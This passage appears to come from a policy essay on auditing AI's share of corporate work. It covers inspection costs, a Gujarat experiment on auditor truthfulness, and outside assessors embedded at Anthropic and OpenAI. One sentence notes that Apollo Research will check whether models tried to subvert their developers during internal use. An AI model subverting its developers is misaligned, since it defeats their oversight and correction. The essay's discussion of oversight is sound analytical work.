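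Patients and borrowers have not agreed to let an inspector read their files. The inspector can do most of the counting with case numbers instead of names, and needs full files only for a sample. Reviewers' privacy is harder to protect, because managers could also use a log of how long each doctor spent on each file to push for faster work. A law could bar firms from using these logs to set quotas, though few workers could tell whether their employer complied.

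The cost of an inspection depends on the method. In the earlier example, measuring the car lender's share to within five points took about 880 files. At 30 minutes each, that is 440 hours, or 11 weeks for one inspector. The foreclosure review cost far more because consultants looked for financial harm in each file. Keeping the log is a fixed cost that would burden small firms most. A regulator could exempt them, but a large insurer might then pass its claims to a small contractor, so the cap would have to count decisions that contractors make on the insurer's behalf.

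### Who examines and who pays

If private auditors did this work, how regulators appointed and paid them could change what they reported. The best evidence is a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, certain polluting plants had been required to submit a yearly audit by a firm they hired and paid themselves. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not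 taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues put 233 of 473 plants under a new system and left the other 240 as they were. They assigned an auditor to each of the 233 at random and paid the auditor from a central fund at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

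Under the old system, 29% of the audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to do this. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs most.

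The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A better-paid auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat readings would be a weak deterrent if plants could keep rehiring lenient auditors.

A regulator enforcing a cap could copy the Gujarat design by choosing each insurer's auditor at random, paying the auditor from a levy on the industry and having a second auditor redo one audit in five. Under those rules, X could not have replaced a critical auditor with one of its own choosing. The repeat audits would reveal less than they did in Gujarat, where a second engineer could take a new sample from the same chimney, because a second auditor at an insurer would mostly read the same log as the first. They would catch a lazy or lenient auditor but miss a falsified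 log, unless the second auditor also used records from suppliers or clearinghouses.

### Assessors inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, two AI companies began letting outside assessors work on their premises. The assessors mainly study risks from the companies' models, but they get closer to the daily work than most auditors do. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give "employee-like access" to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

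Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives METR's terms. The newsletter thezvi quotes Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce published its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The Illinois terms come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

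| Assessor | What it may see | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six staff | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see them, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public, but cannot veto findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | It can request redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what employees say |
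| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | It approves Transluce's staff and any further access, can request redactions and bars published results on internal-only models |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | It hires and pays the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the result, and publishes a summary and a redacted report |

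Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and states that its access is not "employee-like". Its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR will study misbehaviour in one large OpenAI training run, and Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports an objection from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff beyond those it has already approved, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

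None of the OpenAI assessments covers how much of the company's work AI does. Apollo will examine whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use, and the records for that examination would also show the work agents do. But measuring the amount of that work would fall outside the agreed scope, so OpenAI's figure of 5.7 agent workdays for each human workday would remain untested.

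METR came closer in a separate review at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on computing power, headcount and AI usage, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up.

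Neither figure measures the share of decisions that AI makes. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution. That could be true even if people made every important choice, and researchers told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants. METR also had informal staff polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company.

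Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. METR's access did let it disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

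To test Anthropic's statement that AI "leads" 26% of its research and development, an assessor could sample tasks at random, read the logs of what the agents and people did, and classify each task by Anthropic's definition. METR's resident staff may have enough access to do this. They would also need to look for AI work missing from Anthropic's task records, perhaps by comparing those records with the computing power its agents used.

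An Illinois auditor would have a legal right to the records, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the act. The auditor would examine AI's share of the work only if the act's requirements or those controls involved it. The state might not see the evidence, because the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report, according to DLA Piper (2026). The developer must keep that report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so a legislature that later adopted a cap could give inspectors the right to read it.
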